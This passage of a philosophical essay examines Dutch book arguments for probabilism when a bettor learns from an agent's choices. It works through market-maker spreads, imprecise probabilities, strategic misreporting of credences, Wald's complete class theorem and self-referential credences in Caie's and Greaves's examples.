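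In one of their examples, the share is worth either 1 or 11, and the informed customers know which. We can replace it with a ticket on A. Suppose the dealer's credence in A is 0.5, one customer in five knows whether A is true, and the others are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the price. Out of every hundred customers, we expect:

| Customer | Number | Number for whom A is true |
|---|---|---|
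| Informed, buys | 10 | 10 |
| Uninformed, buys | 40 | 20 |
| Informed, sells | 10 | 0 |
| Uninformed, sells | 40 | 20 |

A is true for 30 of the 50 buyers and 20 of the 50 sellers, so the dealer's credence in A should be 0.60 once a customer has asked to buy and 0.40 once a customer has asked to sell. The dealer protects itself by selling at 0.60 and buying at 0.40.

We get the same prices by setting the expected profit to zero. If the dealer sells at price a, it loses 1 − a to each informed buyer and expects to gain a − 0.5 from each uninformed buyer. If it buys at price b, it loses b to each informed seller and expects to gain 0.5 − b from each uninformed one. So

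0.1(1 − a) = 0.4(a − 0.5), which gives a = 0.60,

0.1b = 0.4(0.5 − b), which gives b = 0.40.

If the dealer had traded at 0.50 in both directions, it would have lost 0.50 to each of the 20 informed customers, or 10 per hundred customers. With the two prices, it loses 0.40 to each informed customer, for a total of 8, and makes that back by earning an average of 0.10 from each of the other 80. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account, which says that a market maker survives only if it gains more from customers who need to trade than it loses to those who know something.

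Glosten and Milgrom require that the dealer not regret a trade afterwards. When a customer buys at 0.60, the dealer's credence rises to 0.60, so it still thinks it charged a fair price. It then offers to buy from the next customer at 0.50 or sell at about 0.69. Each price is the credence the dealer will have if a customer accepts it. In that sense the dealer bets at its own probabilities, the ones it will have after the customer has chosen.

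The dealer would also charge 0.60 for a ticket on not-A, because selling that ticket for 0.60 has the same effect as buying a ticket on A for 0.40. The two selling prices add up to 1.20, so an observer who took them for credences would conclude that the dealer is badly incoherent and try to make a book against it.

| Bettor's plan | Balance of the prices | Payout on the tickets | Bettor's net |
|---|---|---|---|
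| Buy both tickets from the dealer | −1.20 | +1.00 | −0.20 |
| Sell both tickets to the dealer | +0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

The bettor loses 0.20 under either plan. The dealer's credences are coherent both before the customer speaks, when they are 0.5 and 0.5, and after each possible request. To make a Dutch book out of the 1.20, the bettor would have to sell tickets to the dealer at the dealer's own selling prices, but the dealer pays only 0.40 per ticket.

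### Lower and upper prices

In a 1991 book, Peter Walley set out his general theory of agents with two prices. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* defines an agent's lower price for a ticket as the highest price at which it will buy, and its upper price as the lowest price at which it will sell. (Strictly, these are limits that the agent may approach without reaching.) L(X) and U(X) are the lower and upper prices of a unit bet on X. Since selling a ticket on X is equivalent to buying one on not-X, U(X) = 1 − L(not-X). The dealer has L(A) = 0.40 and U(A) = 0.60. An agent with one fair price is the special case in which L and U are equal.

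An agent might have two prices without being suspicious of anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes beliefs as a committee whose members each have coherent credences. Suppose the members' credences in A range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent trades only if no member expects to lose. It will then quote the same prices as the dealer. To distinguish the two, we could offer them tickets from a machine that sets its prices at random. The dealer would pay 0.49 for a ticket on A, because it no longer fears an informed customer. The committee would still refuse, since some members think the ticket is worth less than 0.49.

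People's choices can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No coherent credences fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Defenders of imprecise probabilities see these people as rational agents who dislike unknown odds. But according to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that these people act as if someone could manipulate the odds, because in real life a person who offers you a bet often has some advantage.

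For example, suppose someone expects only 25 blue marbles if the experimenter offers a bet on blue, and only 25 yellow ones if the experimenter offers a bet on "red or yellow". In the first case, red has 30 winning marbles against 25 for blue, so it makes sense to choose red. In the second, "blue or yellow" has 60 against 55 for "red or yellow", so it makes sense to choose "blue or yellow". The person's credences are coherent at each point, but they change with the offer.

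The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* goes further and treats the gap between the two prices as a measure of how adversarial the situation is. This fits the dealer with a credence of 0.5, whose gap of 0.20 equals the share of informed customers. It doesn't hold in general, because with the same customers and a credence of 0.9, the dealer would buy at about 0.86 and sell at about 0.93, a gap of only 0.07. The committee also has a gap even when it faces a machine.

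### What a sure loss still rules out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the Dutch book theorem for prices at which an agent will take either side of a bet. If agents may decline bets, we have to work out again which prices lead to a sure loss.

| Axiom for credences | Prices that still lead to a sure loss |
|---|---|
| c(X) ≥ 0 | U(X) is below 0 |
| c(T) = 1 for a tautology T | L(T) is above 1, or U(T) is below 1 |
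| c(P or Q) = c(P) + c(Q) for incompatible P and Q | L(P) + L(Q) is above U(P or Q), or U(P) + U(Q) is below L(P or Q) |

These conditions are much weaker than the axioms. For example, an agent that refuses to pay 0.90 for a ticket on a tautology T passes up a certain gain of 0.10 but loses nothing. We need another premise to require L(T) = 1, namely that a rational agent takes a sure gain. Walley's theory has such a premise and also assumes the package principle.

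These additions still don't give us additivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, lower probabilities are superadditive, meaning that L(P or Q) is at least L(P) + L(Q) for incompatible P and Q. The dealer's lower prices for A and not-A add up to 0.80, but it would pay up to 1 for a ticket on "A or not-A".

An agent's prices avoid a sure loss exactly when there is some coherent set of credences in which each credence lies between the agent's lower and upper prices. These credences don't have to be the agent's own. If they exist, every deal the agent accepts is fair or favourable by those credences, so no set of deals can lose in every case. If none exist, a bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent.

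This lets some incoherent agents avoid a Dutch book. Suppose the agent with credences 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A trades only when it expects to gain at least 0.05 per ticket. It now buys at up to 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, and sells at 0.65 and 0.55 or more, which add up to at least 1.20. No bettor can guarantee that it loses, because an agent with coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45 could accept all the same deals. In general, if the two credences add up to 1 + e, a gap of e between the buying and selling prices of each ticket is enough to protect the agent, so when agents may decline bets, a Dutch book can expose their incoherence only if e is larger than the gap.

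A defender of probabilism could reply that the argument is only about agents who have nothing to fear from the bettor. That restriction seems fair, but it requires more than the rule that the bettor has no evidence the agent lacks. The agent must also be sure that the bettor is following the rule, or it will have a good reason to keep its buying and selling prices apart. A committee might keep them apart even then. To get from a sure loss to the original axioms, we therefore also have to assume that a rational agent has a single fair price when the offers carry no information.

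### Good bets forgone

An agent could avoid every sure loss by refusing all bets, whatever its credences were, but it would also never make any money. Its lower price would be 0 and its upper price 1 for every uncertain proposition.

When a machine sets the prices at random, an agent has nobody to guard against, and caution only lowers its expected profit. An agent with credence 0.5 expects to gain 0.125 per offer if it buys at every price up to 0.50, and 0.120 if it buys only up to 0.40, the limit it would use with the dealer. The lower limit therefore reduces its expected profit by 4%. If it refused every ticket, its expected profit would be zero.

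Caution can have a bigger downside with real customers, because they can also decline to trade. In Glosten and Milgrom's second example, uninformed customers become less willing to trade as the terms get worse. In our version, with credence 0.5, an uninformed customer buys with probability 1 − a and sells with probability b. If a fifth of the customers are informed, the dealer now has to sell at 0.625 and buy at 0.375 to break even, and a quarter of the uninformed customers leave without trading. If half the customers are informed, the dealer can't both trade and break even at any prices between 0 and 1.

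A market with no trades is bad for later traders, because the dealer learns from trades and without them has no reason to bring its prices closer together. Glosten and Milgrom say that a market that has closed will stay closed until the insiders leave or their information comes out in some other way. They suggest that everyone might do better if the dealer could lose money on some trades and make it back on others. An agent that judges every offer by whether it breaks even on that offer alone can therefore be too careful as well as too trusting. It might also quote a wide gap between its buying and selling prices for a different reason, to hide its beliefs and get better terms later.

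Some choices don't allow an agent to decline. Alice must either take her umbrella or leave it at home. She can't protect herself with two prices here, because there is no third option for the cases in between.

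## What if the agent's choices reveal its beliefs and change later offers?

The dealer in the last section kept its prices apart because it could learn something about A from a customer's request. The bettor also learns something about the agent's credences when the agent accepts or refuses a bet, and may then change the price of the next one.

### A favourable bet worth refusing

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and knows that the bettor has no evidence about A that the agent lacks. The bettor offers it one ticket on A for 0.50, and the agent knows that the bettor will offer it ten more later. It also knows that if it buys the first ticket, the bettor will conclude that its credence is fairly high and charge 0.58 for each of the ten, whereas if it refuses, the bettor will leave the price at 0.50.

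| First ticket | Expected gain on it | Later price | Expected gain on the next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 0.10 | 0.58 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0.50 | 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent should refuse, even though it thinks the first ticket is worth 0.10 more than it costs. Buying adds 0.08 to the price of every later ticket, so refusing is better whenever there are at least two later tickets. A myopic agent would buy the first ticket and end up 0.70 worse off in expectation. A bettor that took the refusal as a sign that the agent values the ticket at less than its price might drop its price below 0.50, which would make refusing even more attractive.

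In 1926, Ramsey raised the related worry that proposing a bet may change the opinion we want to measure, just as putting a charge into an electric field changes the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) quote this remark in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, and argue that an agent's willingness to bet on A depends on how likely it thinks A would be if it made the bet, given that it has the chance to. In our example this probability is still 0.6, because neither the offer nor the purchase has any bearing on A. The agent turns down a good price even though its opinion of A stays the same.

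The price an agent will accept can differ greatly from its belief. Suppose the bettor follows the same rule whatever it charges for the first ticket. At price q, buying is worth 0.6 − q + 0.20 and refusing is worth 1.00, so the agent buys only if q is −0.20 or less. The bettor would have to pay the agent at least 0.20 to take a ticket that can't lose money. An observer who took this price for a credence would think the agent violates non-negativity. But the Dutch book against a credence of −0.20 requires the agent to *sell* a ticket at that price, which this agent would never do.

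The agent may not know whether the bettor will react. If the price stays at 0.50, buying all eleven tickets is worth 1.10. Let f be the agent's credence that the price will stay the same. Buying the first ticket and then the other ten is worth 1.10f + 0.30(1 − f), which is more than 1.00 only if f is above 0.875. So an agent that is quite confident of A may refuse a ticket at 0.50 because it thinks there is a one in five chance that the bettor will react. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent doubts A or suspects that the bettor will react.

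This is also why the cheap test offers described earlier work only on a myopic agent. A test ticket that pays 0.01 gains the agent at most a fraction of a penny, which is a poor reason to reveal a credence that will set the price of much larger bets.

### When the bettor expects refusals

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. In the standard example, a central planner raises a factory's target after every good year. The manager knows that record output this year means a harder target next year, so the factory produces less than it could. Workers paid by the piece have the same reason to slow down if their employer cuts the rate for anyone who works fast.

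A planner who understands this won't take low output at face value, and a sensible bettor will be similarly cautious about customers' choices. Suppose half of the bettor's customers have credence 0.60 in A and the other half have credence just over 0.50. The bettor can buy tickets elsewhere for 0.40, so it makes 0.18 on each ticket it sells for 0.58 and 0.10 on each ticket it sells for 0.50. It first offers every customer one ticket for 0.55, which only the confident customers consider a good deal, and then offers each of them ten more.

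If the bettor assumed that customers who buy the first ticket are confident and those who refuse it are not, it would charge 0.58 after a purchase and 0.50 after a refusal. A confident customer would then expect to gain 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 by buying the first ticket and 1.00 by refusing it. So everyone refuses, and the bettor learns nothing and has to charge all its customers the same price. At 0.50, they all buy and it makes 1.00 from each. At 0.58, only the confident half buy, and it makes an average of 0.90 per customer. It therefore charges 0.50, and the confident customers get the lower price by hiding their confidence.

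Hiding works less well if two thirds of the customers are confident. If all the confident customers refused the first ticket, the bettor would make an average of 1.20 per customer by charging everyone 0.58, so refusing would gain them nothing. But if they all bought it, the bettor would know that anyone who refused had the lower credence, and a confident customer would then gain by refusing. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which, out of every 24 customers, an average of 10 of the 16 confident ones refuse the first ticket, along with the 8 others. The bettor makes 1.00 per refusing customer at either price, and it charges 0.58 fifteen times out of sixteen. A confident customer then expects 0.25 whether they buy or refuse the first ticket.

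In the first case, the bettor would do better if it could commit to charging 0.50 later whatever the customers did. Confident customers would then have no reason to hide their confidence and would buy the first ticket for 0.55, earning the bettor an extra 0.15 from each. But once a customer has bought that ticket, the bettor can make 1.80 instead of 1.00 by breaking its promise, so the customer needs some assurance that it can't. Fixed offers therefore have an advantage for the bettor too, because agents can act on their real credences without raising the prices they face later.

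An agent may also have a reason to misstate its credence even when there is only one bet. The forum post *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* describes Artem, who has credence 0.8 in a claim. By reporting a different number, he gets odds that let him win almost $2 more while still risking at most $10. The other party still expects to gain, so she takes the bet. The same trick works in a simpler setup where the two parties trade at the midpoint of their stated credences. If the other party says 0.4 and Artem honestly says 0.8, he pays 0.60 for a ticket he thinks is worth 0.80. If he says 0.6, he pays only 0.50.

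The post recommends a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a good solution for one report but isn't enough if the report also affects later prices. Suppose our agent with credence 0.6 must pay a penalty of k times the squared error of its report, and the bettor then sells it ten tickets at 0.02 below the credence it reported. If it reports a credence that is too low by d, its expected penalty rises by kd², but it saves 10d on the tickets. Its best choice is d = 5/k. With k = 50, it should report 0.50, and with k = 500, it should report 0.59. A larger penalty reduces the misstatement but never removes it, because when d is small enough, the added penalty kd² is less than the 10d saved.

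### Odds that are not beliefs

Skyrms distinguishes working out which odds an agent should post from finding out what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. He expects the theory of posting odds to be extremely complicated, because the best odds depend on what the agent knows about the people it will meet. These odds may be far from the agent's credences and may even be incoherent. He refers to Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) for an analysis of some cases less trivial than that of an opponent who runs the Dutch book backwards.

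An agent with coherent beliefs can have good reason to post incoherent prices. Suppose a match can't end in a draw, and an agent has credence 0.6 that the home team will win and 0.4 that the away team will. The agent has to post a price for a ticket on each team, which pays 1 if that team wins, and must both buy and sell at that price. However, it knows that its only customers will be fans who want to back their own team and never sell. Home fans will pay up to 0.70 and away fans up to 0.55. If the agent posts those two prices, they add up to 1.25 even though its credences add up to 1, and it collects 1.25 for each pair of tickets it sells and pays out 1.

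Someone with incoherent credences may also have good reason to post coherent prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Kennedy and Chihara as well as to Adams and Rosenkrantz. In its example, an agent must post odds on a statement that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but it doesn't know which. Suppose its credence in the statement is 0.6, and the bettor knows the answer and chooses the side. At price q, the agent loses 1 − q if the statement is true and q if it is false. It therefore expects to lose

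0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q.

That is 0.48 if the agent posts its credence but only 0.40 if it posts a price of 1. So the agent should post 1, even though it is far from certain that the statement is true. If the statement is a logical truth, only the agent's price obeys normalization. The encyclopedia points out that the credence may still be more reasonable, because it reflects the agent's evidence.

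A scoring rule can hide incoherence too. Suppose an agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A has to report a number d for A, and its penalty is the squared error. If it weights the two possible penalties by its two credences, it chooses d to minimise 0.6(1 − d)² + 0.5d². According to *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, the best reports equal Hedden's prices, about 0.545 for A and 0.455 for not-A, so anyone who saw only the reports would think the agent was coherent. De Finetti had called it "trivial and obvious" in 1937 that betting reveals a person's probabilities, but he later became less sure and chose a different way to measure them.

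Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found another reason to separate odds from beliefs, which doesn't involve strategy at all. In *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990), they point out that the value of a prize may depend on the very fact the bet is about. Suppose money is worth twice as much to an agent if A is true, perhaps because A would make everything cheaper. With credence 0.6 in A, the agent will buy or sell a ticket on A at the price q for which the expected gain and loss balance:

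0.6 × 2 × (1 − q) = 0.4 × 1 × q, which gives q = 0.75.

Likewise, the agent's fair price for a ticket on not-A is 0.25. The prices are coherent, so no bettor can make a book against them, but they aren't the agent's credences. An agent with credence 0.75 for whom money always has the same value would trade at the same prices. According to the paper, the Dutch book argument can therefore test whether an agent's betting is coherent but can't measure what the agent believes, and the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all have this problem.

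So we can't simply infer from an agent's odd choices that its beliefs are odd. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (1997) makes this point about people whose buying and selling prices differ, since private information can explain the gap, as it did for the dealer. The paper says that some people might keep a gap even with no strategic reason to do so, but that situations without such reasons are unlikely to matter much in economic life. A defender of probabilism can still restrict the Dutch book argument to situations where agents have no strategic reasons, but the argument is then harder to apply to agents that know someone is learning from their choices.

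### One decision instead of many

Is there anything left of the Dutch book argument for an agent that plans ahead? We can stop asking what each choice reveals and look at the agent's whole strategy, which is a plan for how to respond to every offer it might get. In the two-step example, the agent might use any of these strategies:

| Strategy | Total if A is true | Total if A is false |
|---|---|---|
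| Buy the first ticket, then ten at 0.58 | +4.70 | −6.30 |
| Refuse the first ticket, then buy ten at 0.50 | +5.00 | −5.00 |
| Buy only the first ticket | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows what a myopic agent with credence 0.6 does. The agent makes 4.70 if A is true, so this isn't a Dutch book. But it could have done better, whether A is true or false, by following the strategy in the second row. Although its credences are coherent, it makes the mistake of ignoring how its first purchase affects later prices.

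By contrast, no strategy in the table beats the second one in both cases, and an agent with credence 0.6 should choose it. This is an instance of the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. In its simplest form, the theorem applies to an agent that faces finitely many possible states of the world, has finitely many strategies, and may choose between them at random. If no available strategy does better than a strategy s in every state, then there are probabilities for the states under which s has the highest expected value.

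The proof represents each strategy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each state. With two states, the second strategy in the table is the point (5, −5). Because the agent may randomize, it can also reach every weighted average of these points, so the available points form a shape with no dents or holes. By assumption, this shape doesn't overlap the region of points that are better than s in every state. Neither has any dents, so we can put a straight line between them, or a flat surface if there are more than two states.

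The slope of this line gives us a weight wᵢ for each state i. If s pays sᵢ in state i and any other available strategy pays tᵢ, then

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ.

None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could take a point in the better region and raise its payoff in that state until the point crossed to the wrong side of the line. We can therefore divide the weights by their sum and treat them as probabilities, and the inequality then means that s has the highest expected value. Conversely, if another strategy did better than s in every state, it would also have a higher expected value under any probabilities.

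The theorem holds only if the agent can randomize. Suppose there are two states and three strategies, with payoffs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Neither of the first two strategies beats the third in both states. But under any probabilities, one of them has an expected value of at least 1.5, so the third is never the best. If the agent can choose between the first two by tossing a fair coin, its expected payoff is 1.5 in each state, which beats the third strategy in both.

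The Dutch book against the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 is a special case. Buying both tickets gives the agent (−0.10, −0.10), and refusing everything gives it (0, 0). The theorem uses total payoffs for the whole interaction, which already include the effects of the bettor's reactions. It doesn't assume that the agent trades at its credences, or that it values bets separately and adds up the results. This makes the theorem much better suited to an agent that knows someone is learning from its choices, because it applies to the agent's strategy even if the agent misrepresents its beliefs at every step.

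### A representation, not a belief

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent believes the probabilities. Suppose an agent refuses the first ticket and buys the other ten at 0.50. This is the best strategy in the table for any credence in A from 0.5 to 1 (at exactly 0.5 it ties with others), so the choice hardly narrows down the agent's credence. An agent with incoherent credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A would also choose this strategy if it weighted the payoffs by those credences. It would value the strategy at 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.50 and each of the others at less.

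The example in which money is worth more if A is true raises the same problem. The best strategy depends only on the product of each state's probability and the value of money in that state, so we can increase one and reduce the other without changing the choice, as long as the product stays the same. The weights in the theorem could be the agent's credences, or they could partly reflect how much it cares about winning in each state. To interpret them as beliefs, we need another way to find out what the agent values.

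The probabilities also apply only to one interaction. An agent might buy a ticket on A for 0.55 today and sell one for 0.35 next week without having learned anything about A. Judged separately, each deal may be part of a strategy that no alternative beats in every state. But the two deals together lose the agent 0.20 whether or not A is true. The theorem requires consistency only within a single decision, so we have to decide how much of the agent's life to count as one decision.

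The theorem also needs states that the agent's strategy doesn't influence. Otherwise, it may be perfectly sensible to choose a strategy that is worse in every state. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss an example of Hájek's in which someone is fairly sure that he will fall asleep tonight, but not if he bets on it, because the bet might keep him awake. Suppose he can choose between two prizes:

| Prize | If he falls asleep | If he stays awake | Chance that he falls asleep | Expected value |
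|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Dull | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The exciting prize is worth 1 more in each state, but he should choose the dull one. If we treated "asleep" and "awake" as states in Wald's sense, we would wrongly conclude that no probabilities could justify his choice.

Bets on one's own actions cause similar trouble. Rabinowicz and Eriksson report Wolfgang Spohn's argument that an agent deciding whether to bet on its own action doesn't need to consider the odds. If the gain is large enough to make the action worthwhile, the agent can take the bet and then perform the action. It might therefore accept a large bet and refuse a small one at the same odds. Spohn concluded that people have no probabilities for acts they are still deliberating about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that the argument would also apply to everything a person might do in the future,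 and we surely do have opinions about that.

Later prices have the same problem as sleep. In the two-step example, "the bettor will charge 0.58" can't be a state, because the agent can prevent it by refusing the first ticket. The bettor's rule, "charge 0.58 if the agent buys and 0.50 if it refuses", can be part of a state because the agent's choices don't affect which rule the bettor follows. If the agent is unsure which of two rules the bettor follows, combining each rule with whether A is true gives four states. The myopic strategy is then no longer worse in all of them, because buying every ticket gains 5.50 instead of 5.00 if A is true and the bettor doesn't react. An agent that is at least 87.5% sure the bettor doesn't react can reasonably buy the first ticket.

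This repair works if the bettor responds only to what the agent does. If the bettor can see the agent's credences directly, two agents might follow the same strategy and still get different offers, so a strategy would no longer have a definite payoff in each state.

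## Can coherent beliefs do worse when offers or facts depend on the beliefs themselves?

Coherent credences protect an agent from a sure loss, but they don't guarantee that it will do better than an incoherent agent. When we compare two sets of credences, we usually keep the offers and the facts the same. If changing the credences also changes the offers, or whether a proposition is true, the incoherent agent may do better.

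### A bettor who pays for incoherence

Skyrms describes an agent that posts prices on a horse race. One contract pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, another pays a pound if Molly wins, and the agent values each at one ounce. But it values a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at four ounces, when additivity requires two. A cunning bettor can use these prices to take two ounces from the agent whichever horse wins. Skyrms then imagines that the agent will face only one bettor, and that the agent knows this bettor responds to incoherent prices by running the Dutch book in reverse.

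| Bettor | The two single contracts | Contract on "Stewball or Molly" | Agent's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunning | agent sells for 2 ounces | agent buys for 4 ounces | −2 ounces |
| Generous | agent buys for 2 ounces | agent sells for 4 ounces | +2 ounces |

The payouts cancel in both rows. If the agent posted two ounces for the third contract, it would neither gain nor lose with either bettor.

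So the agent expects to gain from incoherent prices if its credence that it will meet the generous bettor is above one half. If that credence is r, and its credence that it will meet the cunning bettor is 1 − r, then its expected gain from posting four ounces is 2r − 2(1 − r) = 4r − 2 ounces.

This is no reason to have incoherent beliefs, because the bettor reacts only to the prices. An agent that believes the third contract is worth two ounces can still post a price of four and gain the same two ounces. If it is certain that the bettor is generous, it can do better than an agent that always posts its credences, by posting a price of ten ounces and gaining eight.

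But if the bettor could read the agent's credences and traded only with incoherent agents, a coherent agent would get no offers, whatever prices it posted. It would miss out on a profit that it could have made with incoherent beliefs. Hájek's answer to the objection from sure gains doesn't help here, because it relies on coherent agents getting favourable offers too.

But a reward for holding a belief is no better evidence that the belief is reasonable than the threats of Christensen's Thought Police were. A critic can say the same about the cunning bettor, and Skyrms would agree. He warns against using that bettor "as a bogie to coerce compliance with the laws of probability". He objects to the agent valuing the same payoff at two ounces when it comes as two contracts and at four when it comes as one. The agent makes this mistake with both bettors, even though the generous one rewards it.

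### A fact that depends on the belief

Sometimes an agent's credence in a proposition affects whether it is true. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example by Hilary Greaves about an employee with a deeply insecure boss. The boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and she cannot hide how confident she is. Michael Caie (2013) used a proposition of this kind to argue that incoherent credences can be rational.

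Let B be true exactly when the agent's credence in B is below 0.5. If the agent has credence x in B and y in not-B, its total squared error is

- (1 − x)² + y² if x is below 0.5, because B is then true,
- x² + (1 − y)² otherwise, because B is then false.

Coherent credences have y = 1 − x, so their error is 2(1 − x)² when x is below 0.5 and 2x² when x is 0.5 or more. In both cases the error is at least 0.5.

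| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | Is B true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | yes | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | no | 1.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | no | 0.25 |

The incoherent credences in the last row have half the error of the best coherent ones. B is false, so the credence of 1 in not-B is right and all the error comes from the credence in B. Campbell-Moore credits Caie with showing that credences of 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B are also best on many other measures of error. This holds for any measure that depends only on how far each credence is from the truth and increases as those distances grow.

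This seems to contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues that for every incoherent list of credences, some coherent list has a lower penalty in every case. It doesn't, because credences of 0.25 and 0.75 do have a lower penalty than 0.5 and 1 in both cases:

| Credences in B and not-B | Error if B is false | Error if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

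But if the agent lowers its credence in B from 0.50 to 0.25, B becomes true, and its error rises from 0.25 to 1.125. The theorem compares credences while keeping the facts fixed, but this agent can't change its credence without changing the facts.

Betting leads to the same problem. A bettor who knows the agent's credence in B also knows whether B is true. The bettor buys a ticket on B from the agent if the credence is below 0.5 and sells one to the agent otherwise, making at least 0.50 either way, even if the agent is coherent. If the bettor can also trade tickets on not-B, a coherent agent with credences of 0.5 in B and 0.5 in not-B loses 1.00 in total. An incoherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 1 loses only 0.50, because not-B is true and a ticket on it is worth 1. The converse Dutch book theorem guarantees only that a coherent agent breaks even or gains in some case, and the agent's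 credence may prevent that case from happening. Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent should not bet at its credences in this situation.

Caie's argument assumes that credences should be as accurate as possible in the world that would result from having them. Campbell-Moore objects that this standard requires much stranger things than incoherence. Suppose D is true exactly when the agent's credence in D is at most 0.5. The most accurate credence in D is then 0.5, which makes D true and leaves a squared error of 0.25. This standard therefore requires the agent to be only half sure that its credence in D is at most 0.5, even though this is a plain fact about its own mind.

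The standard can also require negative credences, and different credences in logically equivalent statements. Suppose C is true exactly when the agent's credence in C is above −0.1 and below 0.5. Every credence between 0 and 1 then has a squared error of at least 0.25, while a credence of −0.1 makes C false and has an error of only 0.01. It is hard to see what a negative credence would mean. Someone who already accepts incoherent credences might accept these results too, but the results suggest that the standard favors credences for their effects and not for being reasonable.

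### Having a belief and adopting it

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, also think Caie's kind of argument confuses how well a state of belief fits the world with how much accuracy the act of adopting it would produce. They discuss another of Greaves's examples, in which Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she has credence x that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x.

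| Credence that the child is there | Chance for each of the other ten | Best credence in each | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1.0 |

Emily can be more accurate overall by having credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, even though she can plainly see one. Greaves took such cases to show that a theory that evaluates beliefs only by their accuracy can't capture our ordinary idea of rational belief. Konek and Levinstein reply that it can, if it evaluates belief states rather than the act of adopting them. Adopting credence 0 would bring about more accuracy overall, but it would put Emily in a state she knows to be less accurate than one that acknowledges the child.

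They explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Actions succeed by making the world fit our desires, while beliefs succeed by fitting the world. Even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is good because it is true, not because of what it caused.

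Konek and Levinstein contrast their view with that of James Joyce, whose 1998 paper introduced the accuracy argument for the probability axioms. Joyce's general theory of choice says that we should evaluate an act on the supposition that we perform it. Konek and Levinstein reach the same verdicts about acts, but they would evaluate beliefs from the agent's present view of how the world is, without supposing that the agent adopts those beliefs. Campbell-Moore similarly proposes that the agent should use its current credences to estimate the accuracy of other credences.

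Konek and Levinstein say that their treatment extends to Caie's case. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B, and knows that it does. It can tell that B is false, so it should think that credences of 0 and 1 would be more accurate than its own. But if it adopted those, B would be true, and it would then think that 1 and 0 were more accurate. So the agent can't be content with the incoherent credences that Caie recommends. Nor can it be content with any coherent pair if it knows what its credences are, so a coherent agent must lack some self-knowledge to be content. For example, an agent that doesn't know its own credence in B could be content with 0.5 and 0.5, since a coherent agent expects its own credences to have the lowest squared error.

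The agent can't settle on an answer because B switches from true to false at a single point. In Greaves's original version of the promotion example, the employee's chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it. A credence of 0.5 gives her a chance of 0.5, and Greaves thinks it is the only rational credence. Coherent credences are best in this version even by Caie's standard. The chance that she won't get the promotion is x, so her best credence that she won't get it is also x. Her total expected error is then x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest when both credences are 0.5.

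Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about a problem of this kind called the Probabilistic Liar. This may be the best an agent can do, but it doesn't obviously remove the difficulty with B. If the agent has no credence in B, its credence in B isn't below 0.5, so B is false, and the agent seems able to work this out.

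Schwarz, whose argument requires the probability axioms to hold for every topic, quotes Richard Jeffrey's view that the laws of probability should be the same for distant planets as for ball games. Caie's proposition might be an exception. But the fault seems to lie in the situation, which undermines any credence the agent knows it has, so it is weak evidence that incoherence is ever rational. It gives no reason to be incoherent about the weather, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

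### A seller who predicts the choice

An agent can also do badly when its beliefs don't affect the facts, if someone has predicted its choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who may buy one of two boxes for 1, or neither. Yesterday, the seller put 3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

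If he buys a box, the probability that it contains the money is only 0.25. His expected gain is therefore 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so he would do better to buy nothing.

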